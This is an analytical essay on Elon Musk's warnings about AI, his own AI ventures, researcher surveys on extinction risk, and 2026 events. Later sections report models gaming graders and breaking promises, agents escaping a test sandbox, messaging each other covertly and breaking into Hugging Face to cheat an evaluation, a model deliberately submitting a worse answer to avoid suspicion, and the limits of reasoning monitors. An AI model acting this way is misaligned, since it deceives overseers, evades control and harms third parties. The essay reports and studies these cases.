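In her closing argument at the trial, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked the jury to compare Musk's stated beliefs with his actions. If he really thought AGI had to come from an open-source nonprofit, she argued, he would have set up his own AI company as one. "He launched it as a for-profit," she said, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. She was talking about corporate structure, but the same doubt applies to the demon remark. The questioner at MIT had asked whether Musk planned to enter the field, and Musk didn't say. He later founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and he now thinks people will probably not be in control of AI in ten years.

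### Leaving OpenAI to go faster

Musk told OpenAI's staff in February 2018 that he was leaving and would pursue AGI elsewhere. Josh Achiam, now the company's chief futurist, testified that Musk seemed to want to "race towards AGI" because he was very worried that someone else would get it and do the wrong thing with it. Achiam objected in front of everyone. He said he thought a race was reckless because nobody knew at the time whether a system left running overnight might be clever enough by morning to take over the world. Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei, then a colleague and now the head of Anthropic, later gave Achiam a golden trophy shaped like a jackass, inscribed with a message telling him never to stop being a jackass for safety.

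Greg Brockman remembered the same meeting even less kindly. In his account, Musk said he would not work on safety because catching up was more important, and that there was no point in "the sheep" dictating safety if "the wolves" did not. This is a serious argument, because precautions take time and a careful developer who takes them alone may only let a careless one win the race. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody takes precautions, even those who would have if the others had. The usual remedy is a regulator with authority over all developers, which is roughly what Musk had suggested at MIT.

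Both witnesses had financial reasons to make Musk look bad, since Achiam's stake in OpenAI is worth more than $50 million and Brockman's about $30 billion. They were also describing a meeting from eight years earlier. But Musk's emails support the outline of their story. On 1 February 2018 he wrote that the only paths he could think of were a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work. In another email he called Tesla the only path to a counterweight to Google. Achiam's testimony also helps Musk in one respect, because Achiam, a hostile witness, said that Musk was in a hurry out of fear.

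By then Musk had also co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants. The first users are people with paralysis, but Musk has said the company's long-term purpose is to let people keep up with AI by connecting their brains to computers. Neuralink competed with OpenAI for staff. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes an email, shown to the jury, in which Musk told a Neuralink executive he had "no problem" with pitching jobs to people at OpenAI.

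### A pause, a new company and Grok

In an open letter in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. Musk signed it, and he founded xAI the same year. The pause would have held back OpenAI while barely affecting a new company that had no such system. He may therefore have wanted time to catch up, although thousands of people with no AI company to protect also signed.

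Musk ran xAI for profit, and OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt questioned him about that under oath in April 2026. Musk said that operating an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and when Savitt asked whether this applied to xAI, he said yes. He said he had nothing against for-profit AI companies and objected only to turning a nonprofit into one, which he called having your cake and eating it too.

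That is a fair answer to Eddy, since a person can found an ordinary business and still object when a charity becomes one. It doesn't explain why Musk, who had called AI probably the biggest existential threat, would accept the extra risk in his own company. The most likely reason is that a nonprofit couldn't easily have raised the money xAI needed, but Altman gave the same reason for OpenAI's change of structure, as Axios reported.

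Savitt also asked whether Musk knew what a "safety card" was, apparently meaning the document AI companies publish about a new model's risks and tests. "Why a card?" Musk replied. He may have been sparring with a lawyer he distrusted, or he may not have known, which would mean he had not been following his own industry's routine safety work very closely.

Grok's record doesn't suggest unusual caution either. In July 2025 it made antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler", and European regulators later investigated it over nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. Pearl (2026) mentions both episodes in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* but treats them as separate from Grok's commercial trouble, which was that even xAI's own programmers often preferred Anthropic's Claude. In March 2026 Musk admitted that xAI had been built badly at first and said it was starting over.

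The two episodes are different kinds of failure. In the deepfakes, people used a tool to do harm, whereas Musk's story at MIT was not about misuse. The Hitler posts are closer to that story. xAI wanted a chatbot without what Musk regards as "woke" bias and got one that praised Hitler, which presumably nobody there had asked for. The posts are a small example of the misspecified goals that Wiener and Russell worried about, although xAI could still correct Grok afterwards, unlike the man in Musk's story, who loses control of the demon.

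### "Let's enjoy the ride"

Musk's longest recent statement is an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, recorded in July 2026 and published as The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*. He expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years. When she asked whether he was sure that people would no longer be in control in ten, he said he thought it unlikely that people would still be in control, because the gap between AI and people would be far wider than the gap between people and chimpanzees, and nobody imagines chimpanzees in charge. The magazine's title for the clip, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), continues with the statement that humans "will no longer be in control in ten years", leaving out his hedge as the headline did in 2014.

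She reminded him that a year before he had put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. He did not repeat the figure or withdraw it. He said the risk was "not zero", but he had decided to look on the bright side because he could see no way to stop AI and the most likely outcome was abundance for everybody. "Let's enjoy the ride, is my philosophy at this point," he said. He added that even if there were a stop button, people probably shouldn't press it.

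Building AI can be a bad bet even if a good outcome is the most likely one. At 10%, the lower end of Musk's earlier estimate, the expected toll among eight billion people is 800 million deaths, not counting everyone who would have been born later. Minton Beddoes asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had that chance of blowing up. "Yes," he said, "but let's say you can't do anything about it."

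Musk was more candid about how he came to build AI himself. He said that he had stayed out of AI for a long time, and had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. Anthropic's founders came out of OpenAI, and Anthropic now leads the field. He had not meant to speed AI up, but it looked as though he had. If all roads led to acceleration, he said, he could be sad about it or "join the club". Few executives volunteer that their best-known safety project made the danger worse. Musk had worried about something very like this in 2016, when he hoped OpenAI wasn't paving the road to hell with good intentions.

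The account has two weaknesses. First, Musk was not staying out of AI in 2018 if he left OpenAI to build AGI at Tesla. Second, if nobody can stop AI, that is a reason not to waste effort trying, but not a reason to add another large laboratory.

Musk no longer resembles the man in his story who is sure he can control the demon. He told Minton Beddoes that it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think he could control an AI vastly smarter than himself, and he hopes instead that it will be kind. He said people should try to give AI good values, most importantly curiosity and a strict concern for truth, because an AI that had them would "foster humanity". Bostrom calls this approach motivation selection, and it is a more serious idea than the story's holy water. But an AI could be curious about people without caring for them, as biologists can be about mice. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis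 is right, a system could be strongly motivated to find the truth and place no value on anyone's survival.

### Rivals as inspectors

In July, Musk proposed that competing laboratories check one another, and he wanted Chinese companies to take part. The laboratories would talk about safety every few weeks, and each would give the others a week or two to test a new frontier model before release, through a connection that did not hand over the model itself. Anyone who found a serious danger would raise it with the developer. If the developer refused to act, the rivals would tell the American or Chinese government.

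Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, stresses that this leaves the state only a small role, as a last resort. At MIT, Musk had been inclined towards national and international oversight. He now thinks that officials without deep technical knowledge can't judge a frontier model. As a recent example, he said it was Amazon that noticed the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Mythos model and called the White House.

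Competitors have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them. But they also have a motive to exaggerate faults, since delaying a rival's model is worth money, or to play them down if that rival will soon inspect their own model. Musk compared the scheme to the American film industry's age ratings, but a wrong film rating does limited harm and is easy to correct. As the owner of a laboratory that was behind, he would also gain from an early look at the leaders' work, though they would get the same look at his. Joining the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share information about threats, would have been an easier first step, but xAI was not a member.

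He recorded the interview just before OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. Two days after the recording, he replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post that mentioned the incident.

### August to November 2026

In mid-August SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers. The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, which relied on five unnamed people, reported that Musk told the staff by video that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. He reportedly also said that AI models would inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before other companies did. The report paraphrases a private meeting, but the remarks fit what he had said on camera a month earlier.

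In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) asked why it matters who builds AI first if nobody will be able to control it. One possible answer, found in the July interview, is that the first builder might choose the system's values even if no one could give it orders afterwards, much as parents influence adult children they no longer control. It is unclear whether Musk made that argument to Cursor's staff. The argument would also require his company to be better than its rivals at instilling values, and Grok is the only evidence of how good it is.

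On the weekend of 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Semana's *Elon Musk vuelve a alertar sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that Musk also brought up one of his own warnings from twelve years before, one about nuclear weapons rather than the demon remark. Headlines such as *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) slightly overstated his support. Musk later made clear that he agreed with Amodei about the danger but not with the whole plan for slowing down and regulating, according to *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper).

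On Monday 14 September, Musk appeared at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. "The danger of AI is very significant at this point," he said (quoted in Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). He thought people should believe the staff of Anthropic and OpenAI when they called their models very dangerous. He also mocked laboratories that announce a 10% chance of destroying humanity and then ask investors how many shares they would like. But SpaceX had sold shares to the public only months earlier, and Minton Beddoes had put it to him that, judging by its prospectus, the company seemed to expect most of its revenue to come from AI.

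At the same event, Musk answered a question about AI ending humanity by saying that he didn't want to disappoint anyone, but everybody was going to die eventually. *Elon Musk'tan "yapay zeka" açıklaması* (Topçu, 2026) gives the fullest version, in Turkish. He had dodged the question about killer robots in July with much the same line. It is a poor answer, because the death of the species is a different loss from the death of each individual in turn. It is also weak evidence of what he believes either way, since he joked about the demon too.

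In October, on a podcast with his biographer Walter Isaacson, Musk again doubted that people could stay in charge of a far greater digital intelligence. Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that he also proposed changing the stories people tell about AI. The proposal makes some sense, since chatbots learn from human writing, which includes stories about murderous machines. It is still surprising from Musk, who in 2014 compared developing AI to summoning a demon with a pentagram.

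By late November, SpaceX was renting data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Musk was reportedly so unhappy with his own AI unit's progress that he renamed its engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026).

### Fear, rivalry or publicity

One explanation is that Musk was sincerely afraid, failed to stop what he feared, and decided that he had better take part. Another is that his concern grows when a rival is winning. A third is that talk of doom is good publicity for a man who sells AI. The dates help to tell these explanations apart, though not completely.

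| When | Who was ahead | What Musk said or did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Google, which had bought DeepMind | Called AI probably the biggest existential threat |
| February 2018 | Google | Left OpenAI to build AGI faster |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Signed the call for a pause and founded xAI |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Advised people to enjoy the ride |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Said SpaceX had to build the technology first |
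| September 2026 | Anthropic | Called the danger "very significant" |

Publicity is a poor explanation for Musk's early warnings. In 2014 he had no AI company to promote, and he was more alarmed in private than on stage. Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive after 2023. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the American AI companies are frightened of competition, and that a story about dangerous superintelligence might let them stop fighting each other and win protection from China. Musk doesn't fit this argument well. He told The Economist that Chinese companies had a good chance of leading the field, he opposed banning American firms from using their models, and his admission about xAI did not help to sell anything.

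The idea that Musk worries most when he is losing fits 2018 and 2023 well. Altman offered a version of it at the trial when he attributed Musk's attacks on OpenAI to "jealousy". But someone else was ahead on every date in the table, so nobody has seen how Musk talks about the danger when he leads. The summer of 2026 counts against the idea, because Anthropic was in front in both July and September, yet Musk was cheerful in one month and grave in the other. He also praised Anthropic's people, saying nobody he had met there had set off his "evil detector". His mood may simply change, since he said AI could take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, according to The Economist's article on the interview, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

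The explanation that Musk sincerely feared AI and then joined in building it fits the most dates, and it also explains some of the rivalry. If he thinks AI is dangerous partly because the wrong people might own it, he would worry more when people he distrusts are ahead. But this doesn't explain how little the fear has restrained him. He has also given reasons for building AI that have nothing to do with safety. *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is ‘1,000% going to go bankrupt’* (Ma, 2026) reported his view that only AI and robots can save the country from its debts. In July 2025, the week of the Hitler posts, he said he would want to be there to see AI even if it turned out badly for humanity (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). The Economist's article judged that looking on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests", and that seems right.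 He probably does believe the warning, but his reasons for going ahead also suit his companies.

### Whether it counts against the warning

Musk's building of AI doesn't make his warning wrong, just as a doctor who smokes can still be right about cigarettes. Bostrom and Wiener made their arguments before Musk had an AI company, and nothing he has done since changes those arguments. His conduct matters more to anyone who took the danger seriously because he did. In 2014 The Independent gave his warning "particular weight" because of his business record. Readers who accepted that reasoning should now also consider his later record, including his purchase of Cursor for $60 billion to catch up.

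Musk's career bears on one part of the demon comparison, the claim that people would build such a system deliberately. He had thought about the danger for longer than most of his competitors and expected to lose control, but he built AI anyway, partly because he was sure that somebody else would. Musk isn't stupid, so his example counts against LeCun's view that only very stupid people would let AI become an existential threat.

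## Have expert opinion and the evidence moved towards the warning?

In his answer at MIT, Musk made three claims that people can check regardless of whether he lived up to them. He guessed that AI was the biggest existential threat, implied with his pentagram story that its makers overrate their control, and leaned towards government oversight. In 2014 people had little except argument to test these claims. Since then researchers have surveyed thousands of AI specialists, and in 2026 AI systems did some of what the arguments had described.

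### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led the best-known series of surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, of whom 352 (21%) replied. The researchers asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to give a probability to each of five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad.

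Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked the question again in the autumn of 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out, and published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They invited authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15%) took part. They also asked each participant one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is close to the definition of an existential threat.

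| Year | Replies | What respondents gave a probability for | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 in the whole survey | An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if machines outdo people at everything | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,704 | The same | 5% |
| 2023 | 1,321 | Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | 655 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 2023 | 661 | Human inability to control future AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 10% |

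The median answer to the repeated question didn't change in seven years, and the average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. But researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner. In 2022 their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. They also took the problem more seriously. The share who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. The share who ranked Stuart Russell's argument about misspecified goals among the most important problems in the field rose from 5% to 13%, and another 41% called it very important.

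The probabilities are rough. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction from AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI of any kind. Yet people asked the narrower question gave a median twice as high as those asked the broader one. The groups were different people, chosen at random, and the narrower wording presumably brought a particular disaster to mind. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates' answers differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

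Thomas Dietterich, who received one of the 2015 safety grants, declined to take the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some made respondents assume machines would eventually be able to outdo people at everything. The second complaint is fair for the question on outcomes, but it doesn't apply to the three on extinction, which didn't require that assumption and got similar answers.

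Dietterich might still be right that worried people are keener to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that people who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that a committed minority produced the result. But 5% may still be a poor forecast, since someone who has barely considered a question may pick it because it sounds small.

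None of these questions tests Musk's claim directly, because he ranked AI against other dangers. A researcher who gives AI a 5% chance of ending humanity might give engineered viruses a 6% chance. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a comparison in which AI contributes about three percentage points to the total probability of catastrophe, more than any other danger listed. That agrees with Musk's ranking, but estimates for the other dangers are just as uncertain.

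The newer surveys are harder to compare. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn about them. A different survey, covered by Tech Brew (2025), ended with a complaint that "the loud voices of a few powerful people", a description that could include Musk, were drowning out a wide range of views among researchers.

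*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% of respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, while 38% had preferred faster progress. Opinion has probably shifted, though the two surveys used different questions and may have reached different kinds of researcher.

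### Hinton, Bengio and Christiano

Some of the most respected people in the field publicly changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Yoshua Bengio, who in 2015 had worried that alarm about AI would confuse the public, began warning of catastrophe in 2023. Both men had heard the arguments about control long before. They mainly revised their estimate of how soon the problem would arrive, after language models improved faster than they had expected.

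That month both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war, as quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Musk had gone further by ranking AI above those dangers. Still, FLI's open letter of January 2015 did not contain the word "risk", and eight years later the leaders of the field were willing to use the word "extinction".

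Paul Christiano spoke at Hinton's annual lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and later AI safety at a US government institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He opened on 9 November by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant a world where AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and where anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

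Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. If a takeover that soon would need such a system, the two figures imply about a 30% chance that people would lose control of it once it existed. He also thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and hoped that AI systems would work out a solution in time. His estimates are worrying, but much less pessimistic than Musk's "Doesn't work out", which suggests that attempts at control fail as a rule.

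Christiano has worked on this problem for most of his career, so he did not convert to this worry as Bengio did. But the timing he gives is new. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano said in September he "now" saw a meaningful risk of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term".

### Researchers who still reject the claim

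Experts still disagree about the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI), with Hinton and Christiano at about 50%. The estimates come from the website of a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, and the people named were not all answering the same question. The paper also describes two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't.

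LeCun has argued in recent years that today's language models have no working picture of the physical world and can't plan well, so making them bigger won't produce human-level intelligence. He expects engineers to build machines of a different design, with built-in limits on their behaviour. Rodney Brooks made a related point to IEEE Spectrum in May 2023, saying that people confuse a machine's performance with competence. When a person does something well, we can guess what else that person can do, and Brooks thinks people wrongly make the same guess about machines.

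These are good reasons to doubt that a system that writes excellent code is close to doing everything people do, but weaker reasons to dismiss the danger. A system that does damage by breaking into computers does not need the skilful hands that Brooks listed among his requirements in 2014, and it may not need to intend harm.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most developed case for scepticism in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and governments adopt new tools slowly and give them responsibility only after they have proved reliable. They argue that a machine that took its instructions too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one. They think people can keep control through ordinary measures such as monitoring,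 audits and tight limits on what a system can access. They also distrust numerical estimates of extinction risk because there are no past cases to base them on, and the survey results tend to support them on that point.

Their argument depends on people noticing failures while the stakes are small and on companies actually using the ordinary means. Events in July 2026 tested both assumptions.

### Models that work for the grade

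Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an automated grader scores each attempt. They hope the model learns to do what they want, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. These outcomes are hard to tell apart because they produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate them. Researchers from the testing organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned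 the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For copies from an earlier stage, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. Later versions also leaned more towards the coding styles they believed the grader liked, and away from those they believed users or developers liked.

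The versions in this experiment had no safety training, so the numbers don't describe the public version of o3. The trend was also stronger on some tests than on others, and some models identified the set-up as a test and chose what the examiners seemed to want. But the result is close to what Russell and Wiener had feared, because the score stood in for what the developers wanted, and with more training the model's behaviour followed the score.

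### The escape at OpenAI

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a closed test environment during a security evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They did it "in order to cheat on an evaluation", as the headline of Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) put it. OpenAI published its own explanation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August.

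The evaluation measured how well models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. An unreleased research model caused most of the damage. OpenAI ran many copies of it as agents, which take a long series of actions on their own. It intended each copy to work alone without internet access, but the agents found ways to reach the internet and leave one another messages. They then shared discoveries and divided up the work. No person had told them to attack anyone outside the test.

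Much of the trouble came from tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from that group. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere. Most soon had an answer that would have passed, but they had read that the grader might also check how they got it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra work didn't help them pass.

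Bostrom's imaginary machine that makes 32 paperclips and then counts them over and over behaves in much the same way. Real agents did too when they turned from their own tasks to collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts that kind of acquisition.

Some agents read the messages, called the break-in "clearly unethical" and refused to join. One noted that it should not harm real systems and paused, but went ahead once another agent had written "GO".

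The episode bears most directly on Musk's second claim, that the makers are too sure of their safeguards. OpenAI had tested the closed environment and trusted it. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents sending messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much this mattered. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own models were responsible. Outside experts told Nolan (2026) that OpenAI may have passed its own internal red lines, and that the models might already belong in a risk category that the company's policies treat as too dangerous for business as usual.

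Narayanan and Kapoor could draw some support from the same account. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it hadn't run them on this evaluation. It estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The tendency to attack infrastructure could also fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public products. Ordinary precautions would therefore probably have worked if the company had used them. But the harm came from a model that OpenAI had not released, so caution among customers could not have prevented it. Reading a model's reasoning also won't catch every case because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

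OpenAI regained control, unlike the man with the holy water in Musk's remark. It stopped the evaluations, restricted access to the model and paused part of its training. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The company called the incident a "warning shot".

### A bad goal or a hostile agent

Both findings are consistent with a misspecified goal, and neither requires ill will towards people. The o3 versions broke promises when they believed it would raise their score, and the agents broke into another company to get a better mark on a test. The o3 versions were mostly honest when they believed honesty would raise their score, which would be unusual for something as malicious as the word "demon" suggests.

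To show that AI is a hostile agent, researchers would need to find a system that holds the same aim across unrelated tasks, pursues it when no grader is involved, and harms people even when this lowers its reward. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. The second kind would stop seeking approval once nobody could correct it, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Their experiment can't distinguish the two, since both would do what the grader approves of while being graded.

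There is some evidence of concealment. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a model that obtained a test's answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This was deception, but its purpose was to do well on the test. AI researchers seem to have expected roughly this. In the 2023 survey, 82% thought it likely that by 2043 some advanced systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. They rated taking "actions to attain power" the least likely of the 11 traits listed.

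The motive made no difference to Hugging Face, but it affects what people should do. Developers can write better graders and teach models to stop when a task is impossible, and OpenAI says it is doing both. Those remedies would do little against a system that only pretended to learn from them.

### Musk's deadline

In his deleted Edge.org comment, Musk had put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within ten years at most, a period that ended in November 2024. By then people had used AI for fraud and fake images, and it had made many harmful mistakes, but no system had escaped its makers' control and done grave damage. His prediction was wrong if he meant an event of the kind he described at MIT.

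The nearest thing to such an event came in July 2026, about 20 months after his deadline, and it killed nobody. Someone could still defend the forecast by reading "risk" to mean only that the danger had become real by 2024, but that reading makes the forecast hard to prove wrong because it doesn't require anything to have happened.

Musk's claim that outsiders underestimated the speed of AI progress has proved more accurate than his deadline, and he was less wrong about the pace than many of his critics. Brooks had spoken of a few hundred years, and Andrew Ng had compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars. In the 2016 poll of AAAI fellows, 92.5% put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out. Nobody can confirm that forecast before 2041, but it could fail much sooner. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of such a system within a year if development doesn't slow. The wider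 field also underestimated the pace. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2016 expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT was writing them at the end of 2022.

### Calls for oversight

In 2014, Musk's mild suggestion that regulators might step in, "maybe at the national and international level", would have put him at odds with most of the AI industry, where it is now a common position. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They said competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, which is a better argument for oversight than any Musk gave at MIT.

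In September the heads of several laboratories themselves called for a slowdown. An expert told CNA (2026) that getting companies and countries to agree might be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear treaties. The Trump administration has mostly resisted binding rules and argues that America can't pause because China won't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Critics in China dismissed the American calls as a "Cold War tactic", a phrase quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

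Musk spoke only of oversight, but the laboratory heads also speak of slowing down. Their support doesn't prove that the rules are needed, because rules that slow every company can help the leader stay ahead. But the employees who signed in July asked for limits on their own work.
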